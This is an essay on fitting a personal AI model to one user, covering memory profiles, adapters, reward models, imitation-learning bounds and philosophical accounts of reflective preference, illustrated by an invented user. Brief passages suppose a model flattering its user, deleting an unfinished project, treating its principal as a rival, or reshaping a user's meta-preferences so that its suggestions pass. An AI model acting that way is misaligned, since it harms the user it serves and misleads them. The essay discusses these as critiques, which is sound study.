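# Aligning a personal AI model with what its user would want on reflection

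## How a model is fitted to one person, and what the record leaves out

Personalizing a language model means changing its output according to who is using it. Developers train general-purpose models on large public collections of text and then adjust them toward the pooled judgments of many annotators, so every user starts from the same system. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) makes the usual objection that pooling fits the model to an average user who may not exist. A fitted model is one adapted to a single person's data, by changing its weights (the numbers set during training), keeping a written profile of the person, or looking up the person's past records when a request comes in.

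A personal model is fitted to a record of its user's messages, ratings, purchases and corrections. The record mostly shows what the person did, and much less about whether they were glad of it afterwards. Habit is what a person regularly does, whether or not they approve of it. Considered intent is what they would choose with adequate information, time and self-control, though philosophers dispute how to define that exactly. Endorsement is a person's approval of an action or outcome when they review it. It is easier to observe than considered intent, but is at best evidence of it. Even a model that predicts someone very well may only repeat their habits rather than serve their considered intent.

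Maya, an invented user, orders takeaway on 70 of 100 evenings and cooks on the other 30. Each morning she reviews the previous evening's choice. She approves of all 30 cooked meals and 20 of the takeaways, but wishes she had cooked on the other 50 evenings. Her delivery app has all 100 choices on file but none of her reviews, which she keeps in her head.

### Five ways to fit a model

The method that needs the least computation places a stored text summary of the user, called a memory profile, in the model's input without changing the model's weights. Sampson and Bogen (2025) explain in *It's (Getting) Personal* that developers store chat logs or summaries of them and supply these to the base model in later conversations. A general-purpose model writes the summary, with no optimization for the individual. Each request then includes some extra input to process, and the model lacks whatever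 the summary omits. Maya's profile might contain the line "usually orders takeaway on weeknights", but it would mention regret only if she had brought it up in a chat and the summarizing model had kept it.

Users write few of these entries themselves. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, most of which the AI had initiated. The entries often contained psychological or personal data. Gangwar's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer memory system also updates old entries as time passes. Some products replace the readable summary with a string of numbers that another model computes from the user's behavior. Sampson and Bogen warn that this makes it hard to determine which characteristics the numbers capture.

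Retrieval keeps the raw records and searches them when the user makes a request. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) uses a typical version, in which a ranking formula based on shared words picks up to four of the user's past items and software adds them to the prompt. Because this requires no training, yesterday's dinner order can influence tonight's suggestion, but the longer prompt slows the answer. On LaMP, a benchmark that tests how well a model predicts things like a user's movie tags or product ratings from that user's earlier ones, retrieval raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on movie tagging from 14% to 28%. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) objects that a handful of retrieved records cannot represent the full range of someone's attitudes. This objection seems right for predicting answers to opinion surveys, but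 less obviously right for suggesting dinner.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for one user and adds to a shared model. Most current work uses low-rank adaptation, usually shortened to LoRA:

$$W_u = W_0 + B_u A_u$$

Here $W_0$ is one of the shared model's weight matrices, which stays frozen during training, and $B_u$ and $A_u$ are two thin matrices belonging to user $u$. Because these two are thin, there are far fewer numbers to train. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, the two thin matrices together contain 65,536. Developers usually train in two stages. They first train an adapter on many people's data to teach the model the task, then add a second adapter trained only on the individual's history.

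The storage needed for one person is small, but it adds up over millions of people. Training is the larger burden, because every step still runs through the whole frozen model. When Geyko and colleagues trained adapters on an iPhone 17 Pro, a history of 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and 47% of a battery charge. A history of 987 reviews drained a full battery before training finished. Short histories were much quicker to train on. Movie-tagging histories, with a median of 36 records, took a median of three minutes.

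A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, avoids most of this. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) train one that turns a user's example texts into an adapter without any training on the user's device. The compute-heavy training happens once, centrally, on other people's data.

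A personal reward model scores outputs, estimating how highly one particular user would rate them. Its usual data are comparisons, in which the user picked output $a$ over output $b$. Training adjusts the scores $r_u$ so that the recorded picks become probable under

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(r_u(a) - r_u(b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Gârbacea describes versions that split the score into a component common to all users and a component for the individual, so that a few comparisons need only settle the individual's component. A developer can then train the text-generating model toward higher scores, or leave it alone and use the scores to steer its choice of words, an approach that Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, call reward-guided decoding. The system has to store the scoring model or the user's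 component of it, and to pay for scoring as well as generation. It also needs comparisons, and people supply few of them deliberately. If the app counts each tap on a restaurant instead of a recipe as a comparison, Maya's reward model will learn that takeaway beats cooking. The word "reward" should not suggest that anyone asked her.

The last method is to keep training the model on the person's text as it accumulates. The training adjusts the model's weights to make the next piece of text more probable, and the updated weights are what is stored. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) ran one round of this for each of 150 people. They collected the text of web pages from each person's Google history and used it to train an adapter for a very small model. Each adapter made pages from its owner's history that it had not been trained on easier to predict, by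 0.380 nats per token, raising the probability of each word piece by nearly half. But about 0.27 nats of that gain also appeared on strangers' pages, so only the remaining 0.107 was specific to the person.

The study then compared the models' answers on 36 multiple-choice knowledge questions with the participants' own answers. Under the main scoring method, the model's top answer matched the person's 33.7% of the time before training and 32.9% after, which was not a significant difference. On questions a person had got wrong, the adapter lowered the probability the model gave to that person's particular mistake. This is weak evidence about personal models in general, because a general-knowledge quiz is a narrow test and the base model knew less than the participants did. It does show that predicting the text on someone's screen can be very different from predicting their answers. Wigbels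 and colleagues tentatively suggest that the text a person has had on screen is a poor guide to what they retained from it. Continued training on a narrow body of text, without general text mixed in, also tends to degrade a model's general abilities, including its ability to follow instructions.

### What the training objective measures

The trained methods differ in where they put the numbers and very little in what they do with them. Let $x_i$ be a recorded situation and $y_i$ what user $u$ wrote or chose in it. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the record most probable:

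$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, u)$$

For text, $y_i$ is the next word piece, and engineers usually reverse the sign of the same quantity and call it a cross-entropy loss, which they minimize. For a reward model, $y_i$ is the choice between two outputs.

Suppose Maya's model has a single adjustable number, the probability $p$ that she orders takeaway. The sum becomes $70 \log p + 30 \log(1-p)$. Setting its slope to zero gives $70/p = 30/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.7$, where the sum is about −61. A model with $p = 0.2$ would match her reviews, which favor takeaway on only 20 evenings in 100, but it scores about −119, which is far worse. Training would push $p$ back toward 0.7.

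The app's suggestion depends on how it uses the number. If it always suggests the more likely option, it will always suggest takeaway. The table compares that rule with some others.

| How the app chooses its suggestion | Evenings that match what Maya did | Evenings that match her review |
|---|---|---|
| Always takeaway | 70 | 20 |
| Always cooking | 30 | 80 |
| Takeaway at random, with probability 0.7 | 58 on average | 38 on average |
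| Perfect prediction of each evening | 100 | 50 |

The most important row is the last, where the model has Maya's calendar, her sleep data and the contents of her fridge, and is assumed to predict correctly what she does every evening. Its suggestions match her review on 50 evenings, the 20 when she approved of her takeaway and the 30 when she cooked. That is better than always suggesting takeaway, but much worse than always suggesting that she cook. How often Maya approves of what she does therefore limits how much better prediction can help her.

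Now imagine a second user with the same 100 choices who enjoyed every takeaway. The sum is identical for both women, term by term, and so is the fitted model. No amount of optimization separates them, because the fact that distinguishes them never enters the calculation. (Whether richer behavioral data might contain traces of it, such as an abandoned order or a saved recipe, is a harder question.)

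The problem comes from the data rather than from maximizing likelihood. If the app collected Maya's reviews, a developer could maximize their likelihood instead, and the same arithmetic would give $p = 0.2$. But such data are scarce. Guan and colleagues distinguish explicit preferences, which people state, from implicit ones, which developers infer from posts, clicks and ratings. Explicit preferences are precise, but users are often reluctant to state them, unable to put them into words or unaware of them, so systems rely on implicit ones. Memory profiles and retrieval don't train the model on the individual, but they use the same record, and a prompt containing four past takeaway orders makes the model more likely to suggest a fifth.

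Likelihood does not reliably measure even how well a model imitates a person. Augenstein and colleagues compared three ways of personalizing long-form writing: examples in the prompt, individually trained adapters and generated adapters. Putting examples in the prompt gave the best cross-entropy, but its text had the least word overlap with what the users had written.

### Whether each user needs a private adapter

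In 2026, Geyko and colleagues tested private adapters on the heaviest users of each LaMP task and found uneven gains. In movie tagging, training on a user's own history raised accuracy from 36.1% to 48.8%, while training on another user's history added only 1.2 points, so the gain was personal. On news categorization and headline writing, the gain was below one point. A few people account for much of the movie-tagging result. Averaged per user, the improvement was 3 points. Users with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points, and the eight users with 100 or more gained 17.

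Most people's histories on any one task are short, so a model with many adjustable numbers can overfit, memorizing the few examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Li and colleagues work with opinion surveys, where a person may have answered 20 to 40 questions. Instead of training a full private adapter for each user, they take the directions of change that a shared adapter has already learned and fit a small correction. This needs about 2% as many parameters as a private adapter, takes one or two minutes per user on a data-center chip, and predicts answers as well or better on most of their datasets. On a Pew survey about trust in science, accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 75.5% for private adapters built on the same base model. But on the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, an adapter shared by all users gave the best result.

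Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, go further and fit only eight numbers per user, compared with 4.19 million in the private adapters they test against. They first examined adapters trained separately for different people and found that these shared much of their structure. A set of 32 directions learned from some users' adapters, under 1% of the directions available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. Their system therefore keeps one bank of components for all users. It selects components based on the user's history, adjusts the mixture for the current request, and uses the eight numbers to make a final correction. It had the best average score on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks, sometimes by a wide margin and sometimes by less than half a point. For 1,024 users, it would need about 151 megabytes of storage, compared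 with 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters.

Nearly all the personal information lies in which shared patterns a user's history selects, rather than in the eight-number correction, and those patterns come from other people's data. When Sui and colleagues removed the correction, movie-tagging accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 63.4%. When they also drew the candidate components at random, ignoring the user's history, it fell to 49.7%. With ten evenings on file, Maya would get suggestions shaped largely by what users with similar records went on to do. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their generated adapters, which is that a user unlike anyone in the training population would probably still need individual fine-tuning.

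### A record that ages, and four aims

Everything so far treats Maya's tastes as fixed. Preference drift is any change over time in what a person wants, including change caused by the app's own suggestions. Reward lock-in occurs when a system keeps serving, or restores, the preferences a person had when it was trained. Provider lock-in occurs when a user stays with a service because leaving would mean losing what it has learned about them. If Maya took up cooking, the app might still offer her noodles, and she might put up with that because a rival app would have to learn her tastes from scratch.

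People who think about these systems hold four positions on what a fitted model should aim for. The first is that it should reproduce Maya as faithfully as possible, including her habit of ordering takeaways she regrets, and leave any improvement to her. The second is that it should serve what she would endorse on reflection, which, judging by how she feels in the mornings, means cooking much more often. The third, more cautious position is that what she has said about dinner should take priority over anything inferred from her orders. This position is best developed in medicine, where doctors and relatives must sometimes choose for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. People who hold the fourth position doubt that there is a settled preference to find, since a suggestion repeated every evening helps to form the taste it is supposed to serve. They ask instead which influences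 on Maya's preferences are legitimate and who should control them.

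## The case for reproducing the person as faithfully as possible

The fullest case for copying the user faithfully is Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026). It proposes a model that trains continually on one person's data, takes on that person's personality, values and preferences, and asks the person when uncertain. Branwen calls the person the principal, the usual term for someone an agent acts for. Branwen has also founded a startup to build these models, and so has a stake in the essay's predictions about how well they will work.

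### What the copy is for

Branwen complains that a commercial chatbot has one personality for all its users. Its makers train it toward average tastes, and they stand to earn more by replacing workers than by helping them. A user who hands such a system their email or writing is relying on an agent with somebody else's goals. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Copying the user reduces the problem by making the agent as much like them as possible.

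Security is part of the appeal of a faithful copy. Branwen's great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle phone scams, so her daughter screened her calls. Branwen expects to need similar help as AI-written fraud improves, and argues that a copy would be hard to trick because it would have no more reason than its principal to email passwords to a stranger. Some readers who discussed the essay online doubted this. An attacker who cannot give the copy orders could still feed it false information about what its principal wants.

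Branwen holds that a person consists of their desires, beliefs, tastes and personality, rather than their memories or body, so a user can trust a copy that has all of these as much as they trust themselves. Branwen writes less than one good essay a month and wants a model that turns a one-sentence topic into a publishable essay, one to three times a day. The planned prototype would train on about a gigabyte of Branwen's own text, including more than a million chat messages. Branwen's essay reports no results from the prototype.

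Three principles constrain the design. Enhancement means that the copy must increase what the principal can do, and must not become a substitute that serves someone else. Mental sovereignty means that it must not manipulate or guide the principal in any way that does not come from the principal, which rules out steering them toward a company's or an advertiser's idea of good behavior. Self-actualization means that it must help principals develop their ideals, morals and personality.

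### Training during use

Branwen argues that an hour spent correcting a frozen model is wasted because the corrections never reach its weights. Thinking Machines, an AI company, makes a related complaint in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, that developers train most AI in a handful of places and then freeze it. Branwen proposes dynamic evaluation, a technique that *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) traces to Mikolov and colleagues. It is continued training on the person's text, done while the model is in use. The model predicts each new stretch of text, then updates its weights on what the person actually wrote.

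The technique improves prediction. In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) ran a model through 100 old books in a row. Updating the weights throughout lowered the average loss from 2.26 to 2.23 nats per word piece, which makes each piece about 3% more probable on average. The benefit was greatest when the books least resembled the model's earlier training data, which Branwen takes as good news for anyone whose writing is unusual. But the model did better still, at 2.20, when the researchers restored its original weights at the start of each book. Without the reset, it often began a new book worse than a frozen model would have, because it had specialized in the previous ones. People also move between subjects, such as from work email to family chats, so a personal model that never resets could have the same problem.

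A more serious question is what the weights learn. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) repeated the experiment on current open models. Those with standard attention, the mechanism that lets a model look back over its input, cut their loss by 5% to 8%. Newer hybrid designs, which already carry a running memory of the text, gained less than 1%. When Saka then hid most of a long document from the models, updating their weights on the whole document did not make up for the missing text on any of the benchmarks. The updates had captured the document's style and vocabulary but almost none of its content.

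In another of Saka's tests, the model trained repeatedly on a sentence giving a rule for sorting groups of numbers. Afterwards it could recite the rule perfectly, but it did no better than chance when applying it to new cases. Maya's personal model might likewise learn to repeat her stated wish, "I wish I cooked more", and still suggest takeaway. *Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) mentions a similar problem with adapters built from documents, where a model could retain a fact but use it to answer the wrong question.

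Saka remedied this by putting the rule in the prompt, recording the model's judgments, and training the weights to reproduce them without the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the trained model scored 0.86, compared with 0.88 with the rule in the prompt. Branwen also expects raw text to be insufficient, and plans to have the model write commentary on the principal's messages and train on that too. The proposal therefore needs much more than next-word training on a person's archive. Branwen estimates that it would also cost over three times as much to run as ordinary use, although Saka's version, which updated only some layers, took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as a frozen model.

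### Choosing what to ask

A passive log of ordinary life soon stops giving the model new information, and extra training does not fix this. Most days are predictable, and people rarely do unusual things or answer strange hypothetical questions. Branwen would therefore have the model look for questions whose answers it cannot predict. One method is to train several versions of the model and ask about the points where their predictions differ. Another is to prompt the model to brainstorm many questions, write several possible answers to each, and choose the most interesting.

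Statisticians measure the value of a question by its expected information gain:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[p(h)] - \mathbb{E}_a\, H[p(h \mid q, a)]$$

Here $h$ ranges over the hypotheses about the person, $a$ over the possible answers to question $q$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The gain is how much uncertainty the answer should remove on average. Saka tested this on a game with 24 possible hidden rules. A four-billion-parameter model needed 9.6 questions to find the rule when it chose them this way, and 13.8 when it chose them at random.

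Suppose a system has a record of 100 of Maya's dinner choices, 70 of them takeaways, and considers two explanations equally likely. Either she enjoys all her takeaways, or she regrets 50 of them. The system then has one bit of uncertainty. Watching her order more dinners removes none of it, because both explanations predict takeaway on 70% of evenings. Asking her, on the morning after a takeaway, whether she was glad of it removes about half a bit on average. A "no" rules out the first explanation, and a "yes" raises its probability from 50% to 78%. Asking on a few such mornings would nearly settle the question.

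This is the strongest part of Branwen's proposal, but it works only if the system chooses its questions for the right purpose. A system that asks questions to predict Maya's orders has no reason to ask about regret, since both explanations predict the same orders. Branwen suggests valuing a question by how much the answer changes a written profile of the principal, or by how much more predictable it makes the principal's whole body of text. A question about regret would score well on the first measure but might score very low on the second.

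### What the mathematics guarantees

Branwen argues that imitating one particular person, with frequent check-ins, is much easier than AI alignment in general and comes with mathematical guarantees. The main guarantee concerns DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell developed and tested on video games in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010).

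The difficulty it addresses is that a copier trained on records of a person has seen only the situations the person got into. When it makes a mistake it may land somewhere the person never went, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make another. Let $e$ be its error rate in the person's own situations, $T$ the number of steps, and $J$ the total cost of a way of acting, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

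$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{person}) + T^2 e.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can reach 100, which means that every step goes wrong. A 1% error rate can lead to this because it is an average over the person's path, and it could consist of a guaranteed mistake on the first step and none on the other 99. The first mistake takes the copier off the path, and its accuracy on the path then no longer helps.

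Ross and colleagues also give a milder case, due to Kääriäinen, in which the copier predicts each output in a sequence from the one before. The formula for this case fits a yes-or-no sequence in which one slip makes the copier's outputs wrong until a second slip corrects them. The chance of being wrong at step $t$ is $(1-(1-2e)^t)/2$. With $e = 0.01$, this rises from 1% at the first step to 43% at the hundredth, which gives about 29 mistakes on average over 100 steps.

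DAgger lets the copier act and records the situations it reaches. It then asks the person what they would have done in each one, adds the answers to the data and retrains, over and over. After enough rounds, leaving aside a small constant,

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{person}) + uTe.$$

The error rate $e$ is now measured in the situations the copier itself gets into. The quantity $u$ is the largest loss that one wrong step can cause if the person takes over immediately afterwards. How much the corrections help depends on $u$.

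| Kind of copying, with e = 0.01 and T = 100 | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Plain copying, worst case | up to 100 |
| Plain copying, Kääriäinen's sequence | about 29 |
| With corrections, a mistake costs one step (u = 1) | up to 1 |
| With corrections, a mistake costs five steps (u = 5) | up to 5 |
| With corrections, a mistake ruins everything (u = 100) | up to 100 |

A bad dinner suggestion probably belongs in the third row. An email that the copy should never have sent may belong in the last.

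Later theory makes the advantage of corrections look smaller. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied plain copying with the logarithmic loss, which language models use. If the person always does the same thing in the same situation, and one rule covers all the steps, the total error from plain copying can also grow in proportion to $T$. If the person's behavior varies, as Maya's does, growth with $T^2$ can be unavoidable, and without further assumptions corrections don't remove it. Foster and colleagues still think corrections probably help in practice, and there is some evidence that they do. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small programming models with a version of DAgger and beat the best alternative training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. But their teacher was a larger model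 that supplied the right action at every step. No person would put up with that many questions, so a personal model would have to choose a few.

The most important term in both inequalities is $J(\text{person})$. The guarantees compare the copy with the person, and Foster and colleagues state that the person being copied is "not assumed to be optimal". If each dinner Maya regrets adds 1 to $J$, her own conduct gives a total of 50 over 100 evenings. The bound for a copy with $e = 0.01$ and $u = 1$ is then 51, and a flawless copy would total exactly 50.

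Corrections can change this, because DAgger copies the person's answers, which may differ from their behavior. If the app asks Maya at seven in the evening, when she is tired and hungry, she will presumably give the answers that led to 50 regrets. If her answers instead match her morning reviews, following them leads to no regrets and the bound falls to 1. Branwen settles hard questions about what is good with "You just ask your principal!", but the theorem holds whether the answers are considered or hasty, so someone has to decide when to ask.

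### Conflicting desires and misdirected ones

Several readers of the essay thought it underestimated how often people want incompatible things. One asked what the copy should do for a woman addicted to online sports betting. It could find her better odds, or treat the betting as a lapse and help her stop. The same reader described people losing their faith or ending a marriage, who would at first want help to stay committed and later want help to leave.

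Another participant replied that users could customize their own models, models could refine their picture of the user with the user's consent, communities could share good practices, and companies could build in firm limits. The participant conceded that these measures would almost certainly not solve everything. Firm limits also fit badly with mental sovereignty, since they put a company's judgment inside the copy. Asking the user regularly seems a reasonable answer in the marriage case. The person has changed their mind, and a model can follow that change if it gives recent answers more weight than ten years of old messages. The bettor is harder because she has both desires at once. She may give one answer on Saturday afternoon and the other on Sunday morning, every week, and a faithful copy would reproduce both.

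Another objection concerns wishes that refer to the person who has them. Maya, for example, wants people to admire her work. A model that copies her way of talking and choosing closely enough may end up seeking admiration for itself, because the "me" in her wish now refers to the model. The reader who raised this objection worried that such a model could treat the person it serves as a rival, and suggested copying the person's values but not their personality or outputs.

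Branwen's own theoretical framework supports the critic here. The essay places its proposal within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a setting where a human knows what is worth achieving and a robot has to find out. But *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) begins by rejecting the idea that the robot should adopt the human's desires as its own. A robot that watches someone every morning can learn that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" It should want the human to have some. This is a good reason to ask the user questions, but it gives little support for building a twin. A developer could avoid giving the model Maya's desires by training it to predict what she wants and act for her, but the result would be an assistant that knows her very well, which is close to what Branwen set out to replace.

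### Better than the original, or merely agreeable

The copy is supposed to emulate its principal's outputs "but with higher quality". One critic thought this phrase hid nearly the whole problem, because anyone who could make a copy of a human smarter without corrupting its values would have come close to solving AI alignment.

Branwen has in mind a more modest improvement, at least for writing, in which the copy would write more drafts, search more and criticize each line more than the author has patience for. Branwen would still spend up to 160 minutes reading and checking each piece. *build your exoskeleton*, an essay by someone who used a model of this kind, similarly says the model seemed like a future self who had already done the research. It made connections that the writer was "almost sure" they would have made in time.

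It is hard to be more certain than "almost sure," because nobody can go back and do the research to check. This may not matter much for an essay, which the author can judge on its merits before publishing. But Branwen also hopes for more than 99% autonomy, and such a copy would send out most of its work unread. The essay acknowledges that the approach does not solve alignment in general. The approach works only if the copy's values drift slowly enough not to matter within one lifetime, and the essay gives no estimate of how fast they would drift.

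"Higher quality" could also go wrong through flattery. A reader who had tried fine-tuning models on their own behavior called the results extremely biased, and saw no way to distinguish a model that matches one's desires from a sycophantic one. This is one person's experience, without details of the method, and researchers have since measured sycophancy in personalized models more carefully. The reader's example was a model that deletes a project from your computer because it predicts you will never finish it. This seems to be bad copying, since most people keep the projects they abandon, and a model can predict that you won't finish a project without predicting that you would delete it.

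A faithful copy need not flatter its user. If someone is hard on their own drafts, their copy should be too. But the copy could learn to flatter, because Branwen plans to train it on answers that the user has accepted or edited, and people accept some answers because they are pleasant to read. Another reader reduced flattery by telling models exactly where to challenge them, but doubted that most people could describe the criticism they need. A third would rather have a "guardian devil" that argues against the user's plans.

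### Whether self-actualization is still copying

Branwen does not want a copy that settles for "mediocrity and stasis", but that is hard to reconcile with reproducing people as they are. To help Maya become the person she wants to be, the copy needs some indication of who that is, and her orders don't provide one.

On one reading of the principle, the model only copies the person. Branwen writes that it is the principal's job to develop themselves and to give the model something meaningful to emulate. Maya decides to cook more and does so, and the model then copies the change. The model contributes little to her development this way, and its suggestions make the change harder until she has made it.

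To give Maya real help, the model has to do things she does not do for herself, such as reminding her of yesterday's regret or asking whether she really wants the noodles. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes such a tool, a patient coach that asks probing questions and pushes back when useful. This would be compatible with mental sovereignty, provided that the standard came from Maya's own reviews. But a model that suggests cooking because of what she says in the morning no longer reproduces what she does in the evening. Branwen's proposed measures for judging a copy have the same tension, since they include both how accurately it predicts the principal and how often the principal endorses its work.

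The proposal as written therefore combines imitation, which supplies the style and most of the everyday choices, with a rule that only the user may say what counts as an improvement, so it is not pure emulation. Someone who wanted pure emulation would have to drop self-actualization and accept the 50 regretted dinners. They could still defend it by arguing that Maya is an adult, that the copy is at least predictable, and that no company has decided for her how she should eat.

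## The case for serving what the person would endorse on reflection

Anyone who finds the 50 regretted dinners unacceptable will want the model to serve Maya's judgment of her evenings rather than the record of what she did. The standard would still be her own, not a developer's idea of a good diet. But the model would now aim at what she would want after thinking properly, which is hard to define. Philosophers have defined it in several ways, and a fitted model would have to estimate something different under each definition.

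### Three philosophical accounts

Harry Frankfurt pointed out in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their desires. One of his examples is a drug addict who craves the drug but wants to be moved by his desire to stay off it. Another addict takes the drug and has no view about which desire he should act on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not about what is good for people, so applying his idea to dinner stretches it a little. A model that followed it would estimate which of her evening desires Maya wants to act on. Her morning reviews are only indirect evidence of this, because "I wish I had cooked" may mean that she disowns the craving or only that the noodles were greasy.

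In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would remain after the person had repeatedly and vividly called all the relevant information to mind. This test can remove desires that people are proud of, such as those they absorbed from their parents. Suppose Maya wants to cook only because she wrongly believes that her usual noodles are worse for her than her own pasta. Once she had gone over the facts, she would no longer want to cook or regret eating the noodles, so the model should stop discouraging them. The vividness requirement is a weakness, though, because picturing a restaurant's bins every night might put Maya off noodles for life without showing that she was wrong to like them.

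Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values* (both 1986), asks instead what a Maya who knew everything relevant about herself and her situation, and made no errors of reasoning, would want the actual Maya to want. In Railton's example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, which are easier to digest. The two selves can have different wants. A fully informed Maya would know how to fillet a fish and might enjoy doing it. But she would also know that the actual Maya can make three dishes and has no energy on Tuesdays, so she would want her to heat up some soup.

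The accounts therefore lead to different suggestions, as the table shows for three versions of Maya's Tuesday evening.

| Maya's situation | Frankfurt | Brandt | Railton |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants her wish to cook to win, but the wish depends on a false belief about noodles | Cook | Noodles | Noodles |
| Her wish to cook would survive the facts, but she is exhausted and would probably burn the food and give up cooking | Cook | Cook | Soup from the freezer |
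| She has no view about her craving and does not know that the salt is raising her blood pressure | No guidance | Something less salty | Something less salty that she would keep eating |

### Considered preferences in recommender systems

People who study recommender systems, the software that chooses posts and products for users, have a more practical definition. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) contrast revealed preferences with considered ones in *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*. Revealed preferences are what people pick from what they happen to see. Considered preferences are what they would pick if they were well informed, had enough self-control and had a wider range of options. The first two conditions also apply to considered intent. Many people complain about outrage online and click on it anyway. They may underestimate how much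 it harms them over time, have nothing better on offer, or give in to impulse.

All three could apply to Maya. She may never have added up what 50 regretted takeaways cost her, her app lists no recipes, and she decides when she is hungry. But the self-control condition can mislead a system that gives advice. With enough self-control, Maya would buy the large tub of ice cream because it is better value and eat a little each night, but the actual Maya would finish it on Tuesday. Railton's version avoids this mistake because the better-informed Maya knows that she is advising someone with less self-control.

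Lazar and colleagues want recommenders to work from goals that users express in ordinary language, and to keep a description of each user's preferences that the user can inspect and correct. Maya could write that she wants to cook on weeknights unless she has worked late. The system could not learn this from her orders alone, however many she placed.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that systems should learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise but wish they liked it. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now, but it won't change their wish to be healthy.

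Ashton and Franklin's categories have to be applied carefully to Maya, who regretted only some of her takeaways. Noodles may be a guilty pleasure for her when she eats them alone on the sofa but a plain pleasure when she eats them with friends. A system that stored one label for each food would miss this. Ashton and Franklin also observe that having a guilty pleasure does not imply wanting to lose it. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to come to like them, which is a wish about future tastes. Maya may have no such wish about noodles and may just want to eat them less often.

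To find out, the system could tell users what it has inferred and let them correct it. If someone's viewing suggests a taste for 1970s musicals and they disown it, the system can treat the viewing as an anomaly. A system that could foresee how a recommendation would change its user could also ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get around these safeguards by changing the user's meta-preferences. If the app fed Maya enough articles about the joys of never cooking, she might stop regretting her takeaways, and every one would then pass the test. Formal objectives that account for changing preferences are one response to that danger.

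### Why the morning should outrank the evening

All of this gives Maya's opinion at breakfast more authority than her choice at seven the night before, although both are hers. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so something else must give it authority. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. But such a commitment seems to show how sure the person is more than whether they have committed to the right desire.

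A better argument for trusting Maya's judgment in the morning is that she knows more by then. She knows how the food tasted, what it cost and how she slept, and she is no longer hungry. But she is also no longer tired, and the economist George Loewenstein has described how people in a calm state underestimate the effects of hunger, pain and fatigue. So at breakfast she may underestimate how hard it would have been to cook dinner the night before.

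When she regrets a takeaway, she is also comparing a meal she ate with a home-cooked one she only imagines. She approved of all 30 meals she cooked, but she probably cooked on evenings when she had the energy, so those meals are poor evidence of how she would have felt after cooking on the other 50. The rule "always cooking" matched 80 of her reviews, but she didn't cook on most of those evenings, and the number might well fall if she followed the rule. An app could test this by persuading her to cook on ten evenings when she was about to order, then asking her the next day whether she was glad she had. Nine yeses would be good reason to trust her regret, while only three would mean it was mostly hindsight.

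What she thinks in the evening also matters. If she orders the noodles while admitting that she will be sorry, her evening and morning judgments agree, and only her behavior goes against them. Helping her resist is easiest to justify in this case. If she thinks the noodles are worth a little regret, the two judgments conflict, and the morning one doesn't take priority just because it came later. Her reviews deserve priority where she is better placed to judge, which is probably true of most of the 50 evenings but not all.

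### Whether reflection ends in one place

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that the idea of a fully informed self makes sense. To compare two lives properly, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Nobody who has lived in ten cities can know what it is like to have grown up in a closed religious community and never imagined anything else. One fix is to have the person live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel saw little reason to trust the person who emerged. That person might see Maya's actual life the way most people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

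Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that facts affect people differently according to their character. An informed Maya would need enough imagination and sympathy to appreciate every option, and giving her these would change her personality. It is then unclear why the actual Maya should care what this different person recommends.

These arguments are strongest against theories of what is good for a person over a whole life. Maya can make a decision about noodles without having lived as a monk. But the order in which she learned things could still matter. If she spent a week reading about factory farming and then took a good cookery class, she might end up with different tastes than if she had taken the class first. "Adequate information" is a more modest standard than full information, but someone, in practice the developer, would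 have to decide what is adequate.

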